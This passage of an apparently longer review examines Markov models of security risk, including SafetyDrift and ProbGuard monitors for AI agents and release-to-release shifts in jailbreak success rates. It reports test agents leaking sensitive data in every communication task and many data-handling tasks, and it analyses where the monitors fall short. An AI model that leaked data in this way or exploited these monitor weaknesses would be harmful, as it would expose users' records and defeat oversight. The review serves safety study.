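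The chain has to track both services together, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, and each additional service would triple the number. Karbowski and colleagues hoped that each service would depend on only a few others, which would greatly reduce the number of probabilities operators have to estimate, but they doubted that the platform's questionnaires would produce a full matrix. Operators can say how strongly they rely on another service, but someone then has to convert those answers into probabilities.

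The overall figure is a risk index, the expected cost of the state that the services are in at step k:

R(k) = Σₛ Pr(S(k) = s) × g(s)

where g(s) is the cost assigned to joint state s. For a numerical test, Karbowski and colleagues reduced each service to two states, working or failed. After ten steps the index was 33.29, with these probabilities:

| | Electricity working | Electricity failed |
|---|---|---|
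| Hospital working | 0.4252 | 0.0104 |
| Hospital failed | 0.2983 | 0.2661 |

The hospital almost never works without electricity, as one would expect. But after ten steps the hospital has a 56% chance of being out of action, and the electricity supply has a 28% chance. If a step is a day, as in the main example, these figures are far too high for a real country. The daily probabilities in the main example would give the electricity supply less than a 4% chance of failing within ten days. The test shows that the software can do the calculation, but the index of 33.29 has no meaning outside the test. The model also covers only whether services are available, so it would count a hospital as normal if the hospital kept running while an attacker copied its patient records.

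### Choosing defences

In *Марковская модель кибератак и ее применение к анализу защищенности информации* ("A Markov model of cyberattacks and its application to the analysis of information security"), Magazev, Kasenov and Trapeznikov (2024) calculate two figures from a Markov chain with absorbing states. The first is the mean number of transitions before a security failure. The second is the average damage if a failure occurs, weighted by the probability of each type of attack.

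Their inputs come from three linked public databases. CVE lists individual vulnerabilities, CWE lists the general types of weakness behind them, and CAPEC lists patterns of attack. Following the links from a company's software to its vulnerabilities, and then to the attacks that exploit them, gives estimates of how likely each attack is and how much damage it would do. The numbers rely on CVSS scores, so the objection to treating scores as probabilities applies here too.

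Magazev and colleagues found that the probabilities of repelling and delaying an attack can come only from experts or statistics, not from the databases. Public databases describe the software but contain no information about the staff who defend it. In the S/E/B example, a database might help estimate the 0.05 chance of becoming exposed, but the 0.60 chance of repair depends on the company. Trapeznikov followed this with a 2025 paper that uses Markov models to choose between security products.

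#### When to wait, defend or reset

In a Markov decision process, each available action has its own transition matrix, and each transition has a cost. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the analyst looks for the policy with the lowest average cost.

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* models a system as operating normally, under attack or in security failure. At each stage, the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. There are 27 possible policies, but most are clearly wasteful. In the three worth comparing, the defender waits while the system is normal and resets it after a failure. These policies differ only in what the defender does during an attack.

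Let p_A be the chance per stage that an attack begins, p_F the chance that an unopposed attack succeeds, and p_R the chance that a reset repairs a failure. Let c_A, c_F and c_R be the costs of a stage under attack, a stage in which a failure continues, and a reset. The average cost per stage of waiting during attacks is

p_A[p_R c_A + p_F(1 − p_R)c_F + p_F c_R] / [p_A p_F + p_R(p_A + p_F)]

and the average cost of resetting as soon as an attack begins is p_A c_R/(1 + p_A). A longer formula covers defending.

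Suppose attacks begin with probability 0.05 per stage, succeed with probability 0.05 if unopposed, and fail with probability 0.60 when the defender acts. A stage under attack costs 2, defending costs 50, a reset costs 100 and a continuing failure costs 1,000. These invented values give the following average costs per stage:

| Action during an attack | Resets always work | Resets repair half of failures |
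|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3.4 | 29.5 |
| Defend | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Reset | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If resets always work, waiting costs the least. Defending would increase the average time between failures from 41 stages to 671, but it costs more than the failures it prevents. If resets repair only half of failures, waiting is by far the worst choice and resetting immediately is the best.

The result for reliable resets depends on the questionable assumption that a failure costs nothing beyond the reset if the reset succeeds. The model applies the 1,000 charge only when a failure continues. That assumption may be reasonable for a web server that attackers have knocked offline, but not for an assistant that has leaked customers' records.

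The model also assumes that the defender always knows the true state. If the defender doesn't, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the defender acts on the probability of each state, such as the 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23 that followed the alert. The best policy is then much harder to find.

The paper appeared in September 2025, but it is a manuscript from 2010 with a new passage on strategic attackers. A journal rejected it because the reviewers found the model too simple for practical use, and its author describes it as "essentially unreviewed". The algebra is easy to check, but the paper contains no data about real attacks or defences.

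### What the studies tested

Abraham and Nair, Karbowski and colleagues, and Pan and colleagues tested their models only on simulated or illustrative systems. Shawly and colleagues came closer to real conditions by using recorded alerts, which they altered. Better data exist for some transitions. Liu and colleagues, for example, used monthly scans of university computers, but those scans recorded how severe vulnerabilities were, not whether anyone broke in. The table compares the models published since 2015.

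| Study | States | Source of the probabilities | Main output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Nair | Vulnerabilities on a route to the attacker's goal | CVSS scores, adjusted for age | Expected steps to the goal | Illustrative network and 2,000 simulated attacks |
| Le and Hoang | Secure, twelve threats, failure | CVSS scores | Probability of failure through each threat | Worked application to a published list of cloud threats |
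| Shawly and colleagues | Stages of each known attack | Training on recorded alerts | Current stage and risk of each attack | Simulations with altered DARPA 2000 alerts |
| Karbowski and colleagues | Condition of each service | Operators' estimates | Expected cost at each step | Illustrative example with two services |
| Magazev and colleagues | Stages of attacks, ending in absorbing states | CVE, CWE, CAPEC and CVSS, plus experts or statistics | Mean time to failure and average damage | Software tool; the abstract reports no comparison with real breaches |
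| Pan and colleagues | Good, Vulnerability, Detection, Containment, Failure | Weibull parameters from IT studies | Failure probability and insurance premium | Simulated power grid |
| *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* | Normal, under attack, failure | Left as variables | Cheapest policy | Mathematical analysis only |

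## Following an AI agent through a single task

When a chain describes an AI agent's progress through a single task, each step is usually one action. Data are much easier to get this way than from weekly reviews, because an evaluator can run an agent through hundreds of simulated tasks. However, the transition probabilities depend heavily on which tasks the evaluator chooses.

### States built from an agent's history

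Dhodapkar and Pishori released SafetyDrift in March 2026 and published its whole matrix, so readers can check the arithmetic. They argue that judging actions one at a time misses leaks that build up over several steps, such as reading customer records and then emailing them. Their state therefore has three parts that carry the agent's history forward:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials (such as passwords).
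- Tool escalation is the most powerful capability it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

These make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels. The counts below follow from the rules.

| Risk level | Combinations | Example |
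|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27 | The agent has seen only public data, whatever tools it has used |
| Mild | 14 | It has read sensitive data and done nothing else |
| Elevated | 10 | It has read credentials and done nothing else |
| Critical | 7 | It has read credentials and run code |
| Violated | 2 | It has accessed sensitive data or credentials, used the network and done something irreversible |

Data exposure and tool escalation can never fall. Reversibility is less clear. The paper describes it as covering all the agent's actions so far, but its update formula keeps only the value for the latest action. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email and then reads a sensitive file. Its state is now Violated under the cumulative definition, although nothing sensitive has left the company, but only Critical under the formula, because reading a file is reversible. The formula would also let the risk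 level fall from Elevated to Mild in some cases, while the published matrix has no falls. The cumulative definition therefore seems more likely to be the one used in practice, which would mean that some recorded violations result only from the order in which the agent acted.

### The matrix and the five-step risk

Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten in each of four categories: data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. An agent built on Claude Sonnet attempted each task several times in a simulated environment. These runs produced 357 traces, or step-by-step records, averaging 8.3 steps each. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps, and a second language model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. The matrix comes from 2,375 transitions in 285 of the traces, and the other 72 were for testing. The 95% Wilson intervals are in brackets, and a dash means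 zero.

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 (0.50–0.58) | 0.32 (0.28–0.36) | 0.14 (0.12–0.17) | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) | 0.13 (0.11–0.16) |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.07 (0.05–0.09) |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | 0.07 (0.05–0.10) |
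| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

An agent in Critical has a 0.93 chance of getting through each step without a violation, so its chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.93⁵ = 30.4%. Elevated has the same 0.07 chance of a violation per step and can otherwise lead only to itself or Critical, so its five-step risk is also 30.4%. For Mild, let mₙ be the chance of getting through n steps without a violation. Then

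mₙ = 0.74mₙ₋₁ + 0.13 × 0.93ⁿ⁻¹

Starting from m₀ = 1, the values are 0.870, 0.765, 0.678, 0.607 and 0.546, so the five-step risk is 45.4%. The results for Mild and Critical are close to the paper's 46.3% and 29.5%, and rounding in the published entries is enough to explain the differences.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why Mild looks worse than Critical. Varying the chance of moving from Critical to a violation across its Wilson interval gives a five-step risk of 23% to 41%. Doing the same for Mild, and adjusting the chance of staying in Mild so the probabilities still sum to one, gives 41% to 52%. The real uncertainty is wider than these ranges, though, because Wilson intervals treat every transition as independent and the traces include about nine runs of each task.

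### Why Mild looks worse than Critical

The matrix combines very different kinds of task. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each task category, an agent doing research and communication had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps starting from Mild and a 96.9% chance starting from Elevated. Whatever the starting level, the risk was between 56% and 67% in data handling and below 5% in system administration and code debugging. Agents in Mild were disproportionately doing communication tasks, while agents in Critical were spread across all four categories.

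An invented example with two categories shows how the order can reverse. Suppose the five-step risk in communication tasks is 85% from Mild and 95% from Critical, and in technical tasks it is 3% from Mild and 4% from Critical. Critical is worse in both. If communication tasks account for half of the agents in Mild but only 30% of those in Critical, the pooled risks are

- Mild: 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 44%
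- Critical: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 31%

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Counting transitions probably made the imbalance worse. An agent that reaches Critical while debugging can stay there for ten steps and contribute ten transitions from Critical, but one that reaches it while writing to a client soon moves to Violated and contributes only a few. The 0.93 therefore reflects technical tasks more than the dangerous ones.

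Pooling also weakens the Markov property, as merging private and public bypasses did in the customer-support example. The longer an agent has been in Critical without a violation, the more likely it is to be doing a technical task, and the lower its real risk. The pooled matrix still gives it a 0.07 chance of a violation at every step.

### Whether every agent eventually violates

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, a violation is eventually certain because Violated is the only absorbing state and an agent can reach it from every other level. This holds in the model regardless of how real agents behave, and a first breach is certain in the S/E/B example for the same reason. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the certainty to the rule that exposure and escalation can never fall, which is only part of the reason. In the experiment, 186 of the 357 traces (52%) contained a violation.

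The model has no state for a finished task. When an agent completes its work safely, its record ends, and the matrix treats it as if it would have continued with the same risk at every further step. Starting from the Safe state, the matrix gives a 44% chance of a violation within 8 steps, 85% within 25 and more than 99.9% within 100. The last figure is an extrapolation, because no run lasted longer than 25 steps.

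Adding a finished state would change the long-run result a great deal. Suppose an agent in Critical had a 0.10 chance of finishing at each step, which lowers its chance of staying from 0.93 to 0.83. The chance that it would ever violate would be

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.10) = 41%

instead of 100%. Its five-step risk would fall much less, from 30% to 25%. The 0.10 is invented, but the comparison supports the authors' own advice to use finite horizons, since agents "complete tasks and stop". It also suggests that their five-step figures are somewhat too high for any agent that is close to finishing.

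*Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids the problem by giving its chain two absorbing states, success and failure. Each working state has a probability of leading to each of them. If recording stops before a run has ended, the observed transitions still count, but the run doesn't count as a success or a failure. The paper tested this design only on controlled or simulated traces, and its "failure" is a failed task, which may be harmless. A security version would need "finished without a violation" and "violated" as its end states. The weekly S/E/B matrix doesn't need a finished state because the assistant is meant to run for years.

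### Whether the monitor does more than recognise the task

Dhodapkar and Pishori turned their matrices into a monitor. At each step it looks up the probability of a violation, given the task's category and the agent's current level, and raises an alarm if the probability is above a threshold. On the 72 test traces it caught 36 of the 38 runs with violations and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. The alarm came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. These are good results, but the counts of violations by category suggest a much simpler way to get them:

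| Category | Traces | With a violation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 357 | 186 | 171 |

A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%).

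| Method | Violations caught | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Category alone (all 357 traces) | 96.8% | 11.7% |

The rule in the last row has an unfair advantage because it was chosen and scored on the same traces. However, the researchers kept the test set in proportion by category and by violation. A test set with exactly those proportions would contain 20 communication traces and 20 data-handling traces, four of which would be safe. Flagging all 40 would catch 36 violations and raise 4 false alarms, the same score as the monitor's.

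The monitor works best with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, according to the paper. Every level in data handling has a five-step risk above 0.5, while every level in the two technical categories is below 0.05. The monitor would therefore flag all data-handling runs and almost no technical ones, unless its thresholds differed a lot between categories. In communication tasks it would flag any run that reached Mild or Elevated, but all of those tasks ended in violation anyway.

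The test therefore can't show whether the chain can identify the runs that will go wrong. Only data handling has a real mix of outcomes, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for it. The chain may still be useful for timing, since it can delay an alarm until the agent has done something risky, while the category rule has to flag the whole task at the start.

The split between training and test data also makes the test easier. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data by trace rather than by task, so the monitor was very likely trained on other runs of the same 40 tasks it was tested on. A fairer test would use new tasks, in categories where some runs lead to violations and others don't.

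#### What counts as a violation

The labelling system can also detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed every personal detail from a summary before sending it could still count as a violator. The authors acknowledge that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. These tasks include client correspondence and press releases, which usually have to be sent, so a rate of 100% may reflect the labelling rules more than the agent's behaviour.

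The same labelling system also supplies the monitor's input. The monitor therefore predicts what its own classifier will record a few steps later, while Claude Haiku has to judge independently what is unsafe, so a difference in definition would count as an error by Haiku. Every violation involves the network, and keyword matching flags every use of a network tool, so it must raise an alarm at some point in every violating run. Its 44.7% result makes sense only if alarms at the moment of violation came too late to count.

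A small comparison of Claude Sonnet with a second model, Claude Haiku, used 20 of the 40 tasks. The chance of moving from Mild to Violated at each step was 11.6% in Haiku's 19 traces and 11.9% for Sonnet. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat this as preliminary evidence that the tasks matter more than the model. Their caution is reasonable because both models come from the same developer. Sonnet's results in data handling support their emphasis on tasks, since its violation rate was 80% across all ten tasks but 60% on the five in this comparison.

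### The test of the Markov property

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared models that predict the next risk level from the current one, from the last two and from the last three:

| Levels used | Correct predictions | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| One (first order) | 75.3% | −0.631 |
| Two (second order) | 81.6% | −0.546 |
| Three (third order) | 83.6% | −0.494 |

A chi-squared test rejected the Markov property, with p below 0.001. A model's log-likelihood is higher when it gives a higher probability to what happened next. If the logarithms are natural, the three scores correspond to typical probabilities of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.61.

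The authors reply that the improvement is modest and that a first-order model is faster and simpler. They also built a second-order monitor, which treats each pair of successive levels as one state and so has 25 states. It caught the same share of violations, 94.7%, with the same 11.8% false-alarm rate. This is a fair defence of the monitor but weak evidence for the Markov property, because if the category determines most alarms, a better model of the levels would have little effect on the score.

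The 75.3% is also less impressive than it looks. In every row of the matrix, the most likely next level is the current one, so a first-order model that picks the most likely level always predicts no change. It would be right only when the level stayed the same, so it would miss every rise in risk, which is what a monitor needs to predict.

The paper's main argument for the Markov property is that the state already contains the relevant history, because exposure and escalation accumulate. This works better for the 60 combinations than for the five levels, because grouping the combinations into levels discards some of that history. For example, an agent that has only read a sensitive file and one that has read an internal document and edited another file are both in Mild. The first can commit a violation by sending a single email, while the second would normally have to access sensitive data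 first. According to the paper, about 200 traces are enough for a reliable five-level matrix, and more would mainly help the 60-state version.

### States taken from a safety rule

SafetyDrift uses the same five levels for every task. *Pro2Guard* (August 2025) introduced a monitor that instead takes its states from the rule the agent must not break. Its developers later renamed the monitor ProbGuard.

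One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The rule contains three predicates, or conditions that are either true or false: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Each state is one combination of these, so there are at most eight states. The chain includes nothing else about the house, which keeps it small, but the developers warn that omitting something relevant can break the Markov property and bias the estimates.

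ProbGuard smooths its counts by adding 1, but only for transitions that are possible in the agent's environment. If the agent has left a state 30 times and four next states are possible, any of the four that the agent has never moved to from there gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

For rules with deadlines, the state must also track the time left. One traffic rule requires a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light to stop within ten seconds. A car that has used nine of those seconds is much more likely to break the rule than one that has used two, even if their surroundings are identical. ProbGuard restores the Markov property by adding a countdown to the state. With steps of a tenth of a second, the countdown has 101 waiting values, one value for no deadline, and an absorbing value for a missed deadline, so the number of states can grow 103-fold. But the countdown follows fixed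 rules, so the analyst has no additional probabilities to estimate.

#### How many runs the guarantee needs

ProbGuard has a proof that, with enough data, its estimate of the probability of obeying the rule will be within a chosen margin ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen failure probability. The amount of data needed depends on how much a small error in one transition can grow in the final result. A conditioning number, B, measures this growth, and the number of visits required to each state increases with (1.1B)².

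For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481. For driving, it was between 10⁷ and 10⁸ because a car's state stays the same in more than 99.9% of steps, partly because the steps are very short. At B = 10⁷, the multiplier is about 10¹⁴, which rules out any practical experiment, so the driving version omits smoothing and has a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. The developers estimate that a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks.

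The developers say they used 30 traces per scenario or task, which is too few for the guarantee to apply to any of the reported results. Even with enough traces, the guarantee would cover only errors in the probabilities, not a poor choice of states.

#### Results in driving

The driving tests used a simulator and seven scenarios in which a car broke a traffic law or crashed. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven. The length of the warning depended heavily on the threshold, and so did the false alarms on separate safe runs:

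| Alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The 38.66-second warning is of very little use, because at that threshold the monitor also flagged every safe run. Only the 0.3 threshold is usable. Three of its seven warnings gave less than a second's notice, and the shortest gave much less than the tenth of a second that the monitor takes to run. REDriver, an earlier monitor, warned sooner in three of the seven scenarios on its strictest setting and later in two, but it is hard to say which monitor is better without REDriver's false-alarm rate.

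In three-quarters of the runs that ended safely, the model's estimated probability of a violation exceeded the 0.5 threshold at some point. The developers blame the strict threshold and errors in the estimates. Another possible cause is that they learned the chains from scenarios chosen for leading to violations. If so, the probabilities would be too high for ordinary driving, much as SafetyDrift's pooled matrix overstates the risk for an agent fixing code.

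#### Results in household tasks

In the household tests without a monitor, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38%. In one experiment, each run ended as soon as the monitor raised an alarm. Comparing the results with and without the monitor gives a rough measure of how well the chain separates dangerous runs from harmless ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

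| Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Reduction in unsafe runs | Reduction in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed runs by the same proportion. ProbGuard does better at every threshold, but only moderately. At a threshold of 0.5, for instance, it prevented just under half of the unsafe runs and lost nearly a third of the completed ones.

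The developers' headline result comes from a separate experiment in which the agent received a warning and could continue. Unsafe runs fell to 14.07%, a reduction of 65.37%, and 47.74% of runs were completed. The reduction depends on how the agent responded to the warning as well as on the chain's accuracy, so it isn't a detection rate. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS*, a systematic review of 38 studies, consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but they note that the 65.37% comes from a single household-agent study and that the guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

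### Updating the model while the agent works

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard both learn their matrices before the monitor is deployed. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model during operation instead. It records each action and its result, revises the observed frequencies and recalculates the probability of outcomes such as success. Its model is a Markov decision process in which the agent, not a defender, chooses the actions.

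The example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs. Its states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and a finished task ends in one of two states, successful repair or failed repair. In Koohestani's illustration, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%.

AgentGuard's main metric is the maximum probability of success, which assumes that the agent always makes the best available choice. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix 40% of the time and looking for similar calls does so 80% of the time. The maximum is 80%, but the agent in the example, which searches the code 75% of the time, would succeed in 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 50% of cases. For a safety violation, the maximum would be a worst case, which is more useful to a cautious operator but still doesn't estimate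 how often violations will happen.

Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and doesn't test whether its probabilities are accurate. Developers also have to define its states by hand. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the states from traces instead. That should save work, although someone still has to decide which of those states are unsafe.

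## Following an AI system through retraining and new versions

A new model version can affect a security forecast in two ways. It can change the system's state at once, by fixing a vulnerability or introducing one. It can also change the transition matrix for every week that follows, because the new model may be easier or harder to attack.

Suppose the company in the S/E/B example replaces the assistant's model after 26 weeks. At the switch, a Sound assistant has a 0.20 chance of becoming Exposed, and an Exposed one has a 0.70 chance of becoming Sound. The analyst puts these probabilities in a separate matrix and applies it once, between the weeks before the switch and the weeks after it. Suppose the new model also doubles the weekly chance of moving from Sound to Exposed, from 0.05 to 0.10.

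| What the new version changes | Chance of a breach in 52 weeks from S |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.6% |
| The state at the switch | 17.4% |
| The weekly matrix afterwards | 22.9% |
| Both | 23.6% |

The change of state has little effect because the company repairs most exposures within a week or two, but the change in the matrix lasts for the rest of the year. A company that tests the new model only on release day would detect the change of state, which has the smaller effect.

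### Retraining as a state

Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko, in *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, give retraining a state of its own. Their system is fully working, partly working, failed or retraining. It moves between these states in continuous time, at the following rates:

| Move | Rate | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fully to partly working | 0.01 | Data drift (new data differ from the training data) |
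| Fully working to failed | 0.005 | Critical failure |
| Partly working to failed | 0.02 | Deterioration |
| Fully working to retraining | 0.033 | Planned, once a month |
| Partly working to retraining | 0.1 | Reactive, 10 hours |
| Failed to retraining | 0.2 | Reactive, 5 hours |
| Retraining to fully working | 0.5 | Recovery, 2 hours |

In the long run, the system spends 82.5% of its time fully working, 6.9% partly working, 2.7% failed and 7.9% retraining. Its availability, the share of time it is at least partly working, is 0.893. Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that retraining is the main limit on availability, and recommend less frequent planned retraining or faster recovery.

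That conclusion seems to rest on a mix-up of units. The paper labels the rates as yearly, but a recovery time of two hours fits a rate of 0.5 only if the rates are hourly. An hourly rate of 0.033 means planned retraining happens every 30 hours rather than once a month. If it happens once a month, the rate is about 0.0014 per hour, availability rises to 0.942, and planned retraining takes up only about 0.2% of the time.

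Planned retraining also cannot help in this model, because a fully working system goes offline, retrains and returns to the same state with the same failure rates. The chain is memoryless, so a system that finished retraining an hour ago is as likely to fail as one that has worked for a year. Dropping planned retraining would give the highest availability, 0.945.

A second variant of the model lets retraining improve the system. It has three copies of the states, one for each successive version of the AI. The drift rate falls from 0.01 to 0.007 and then 0.006, while the critical failure rate stays at 0.005. This method is also useful for security models, because if each state records the AI's version as well as its condition, one larger, fixed matrix can replace a matrix that changes with each version.

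Long-run availability in the three-version model is about 0.900. At the published rates, the system leaves the first two versions for good after about 120 hours on average, so this is the availability of the third version. Kharchenko and colleagues call this model more accurate because its availability is higher, but they did not compare either model with a real system, and they assumed the improvement when they chose the lower rates. They also describe 0.8 as the probability that planned retraining succeeds, but in the model the system returns to the old version with probability 0.8 and moves to the better one with probability 0.2.

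The model cannot represent a version that is worse than its predecessor, which is the case a security analyst would worry about most. Because it measures availability, it would also count an assistant as fully working if the assistant answered customers normally while leaking their records.

### Retraining that makes the system worse

Wang and Machida, in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, allow for retraining that does harm. They studied systems in which one model's output feeds into another. In one experiment, the first model estimated distances from a pair of camera images and the second used the estimates to locate cars. A new version of the first model cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the second model's precision fell from 44.75 to 42.62. The new version's estimates were more accurate within 10 metres but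 less accurate beyond 20, and most cars were far away.

In another experiment, the first model extracted features from social-media posts and the second sorted the posts by topic. The first model's accuracy rose from 0.869 to 0.873, while the second's fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.921. The second model's accuracy on posts about crime fell more, from 0.917 to 0.860. The "retraining" changed the training objective in one of these experiments and the model type in the other. The experiments show that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how often ordinary retraining causes it.

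The researchers' semi-Markov model has four main states, depending on whether each of the two models meets its performance threshold. The system counts as available when the second model does, since that model produces the final output. They compared two policies:

- Progressive retraining updates the first model whenever it falls below its threshold, even if the final output is still acceptable.
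- Conservative retraining waits until the final output is unacceptable.

The first model drifts below its threshold after 80 time units on average and the second after 40 (the paper does not specify the unit). Retraining takes 15.5 units on average for the first model and 8.0 for the second if only the second has degraded. When the final output is still acceptable, retraining the first model leaves the output acceptable with probability 0.75. When both models are below their thresholds, retraining the first restores both with probability 0.5. Drift times follow exponential distributions, and retraining times follow Weibull distributions.

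Wang and Machida plot their results without listing the values, but the published parameters are enough to calculate them:

| Policy | Availability | Continuity | Average uninterrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 77.5% | 48.0 | 37.2 |
| Conservative | 75.4% | 53.0 | 40.0 |

The paper introduces continuity, a measure intended to show how long the service maintains its performance, and defines it as the average time from one loss of acceptable output to the next. That interval includes the outage, so a longer outage increases continuity. This largely explains the finding that faster retraining improves availability but reduces continuity. In the paper's sensitivity table, retraining the second model 1% faster under the progressive policy raises availability by 0.181% and lowers continuity by 0.181%. The two effects cancel, so the average uninterrupted run stays the same.

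The conservative policy still does better in the last column of the table, which leaves out the outages, so outages alone don't explain the trade-off between the policies. Conservative retraining never disturbs a system whose output is acceptable. The choice of policy depends on the probability of 0.75. If it were below about 0.24, the conservative policy would also have better availability.

These measure performance under drifting data, with no attacker. A security version would need to estimate the chance that an update weakens a working defence, and a release matrix is one way to do that.

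### The release matrix

A release matrix shows how individual test items move between safe and unsafe when one model version replaces another. Suppose the company runs the same 1,000 hostile prompts against the old and new versions of its assistant:

| Old version | Safe on new version | Unsafe on new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 961 | 39 | 1,000 |

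Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities:

| Old version | Safe on new version | Unsafe on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The unsafe share falls from 5.0% to 3.9%, but 19 of the 39 remaining failures are new. If the company had added filters for the 50 prompts that made the old version fail, those filters might not block any of the 19 new ones.

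The improvement is uncertain. Of the 49 prompts that changed category, 30 changed in one direction and 19 in the other. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

Some of the changes may not come from the new version. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail in one test and succeed in the next. If 60 prompts each work half the time against a model that never changes, about 15 would move from safe to unsafe between two tests, and about 15 others from unsafe to safe. The company can measure this noise by testing the old version twice and building a matrix from the two results.

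### Whether the matrix applies to the next release

Applying the matrix again gives an unsafe share of 3.5% after the next release and 3.3% after the one after that. In the long run, the share settles at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.60) = 3.2%

This figure would be imprecise even if every release followed the same matrix. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.013 to 0.031 for the 0.02 estimate and 0.46 to 0.72 for the 0.60 estimate. Combining their extremes gives a long-run share of 1.7% to 6.3%.

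A bigger problem is that the security state can change for different reasons at each release. A developer may retrain the model on new data for one release and change its size for the next. The developer may also train the model on the test prompts it failed on, which would improve the test score without protecting against similar attacks. Meanwhile, attackers write new prompts that are not in the test.

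Published counts can be used to check how well the matrix from one update predicts the next, though for accuracy rather than security. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested two successive updates of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 2 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 3. The table below applies the first update's matrix to Qwen2.5 and compares the forecast with Qwen3's actual results. "Lost" answers were right in Qwen2.5 and wrong in Qwen3.

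| Test | Questions | Forecast gain in accuracy | Actual gain | Forecast lost answers | Actual lost answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 3,000 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | 341 | 365 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 0.8 points | 4.5 points | 66 | 61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 50 | 31 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | 13 | 15 |

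On three of the four tests, the forecasts of lost answers are within about 15% of the true number. The forecasts of overall gain are much worse, because the gain is the difference between answers won and answers lost, and a modest error in either can change it a lot.

Using a matrix from a different model family would be riskier. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, the share of previously correct answers that an update lost ranged from 5.2% (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) to 55.2% (one update of Mistral's model).

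The Gemma results bear more directly on security. Attacks succeeded 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% of the time against three successive generations, and no fixed two-state matrix can produce that sequence. If a is the probability of moving from safe to unsafe and b is the probability of moving from unsafe to safe, each change in the unsafe share equals the previous change multiplied by 1 − a − b. That multiplier lies between −1 and 1, so the changes can't grow. Between Gemma generations, however, the share rose by 14.7 points and then fell by 21.4. With only three runs per model, chance might explain some of this, but the data don't support using one matrix for every release.

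#### Items that are more likely to change

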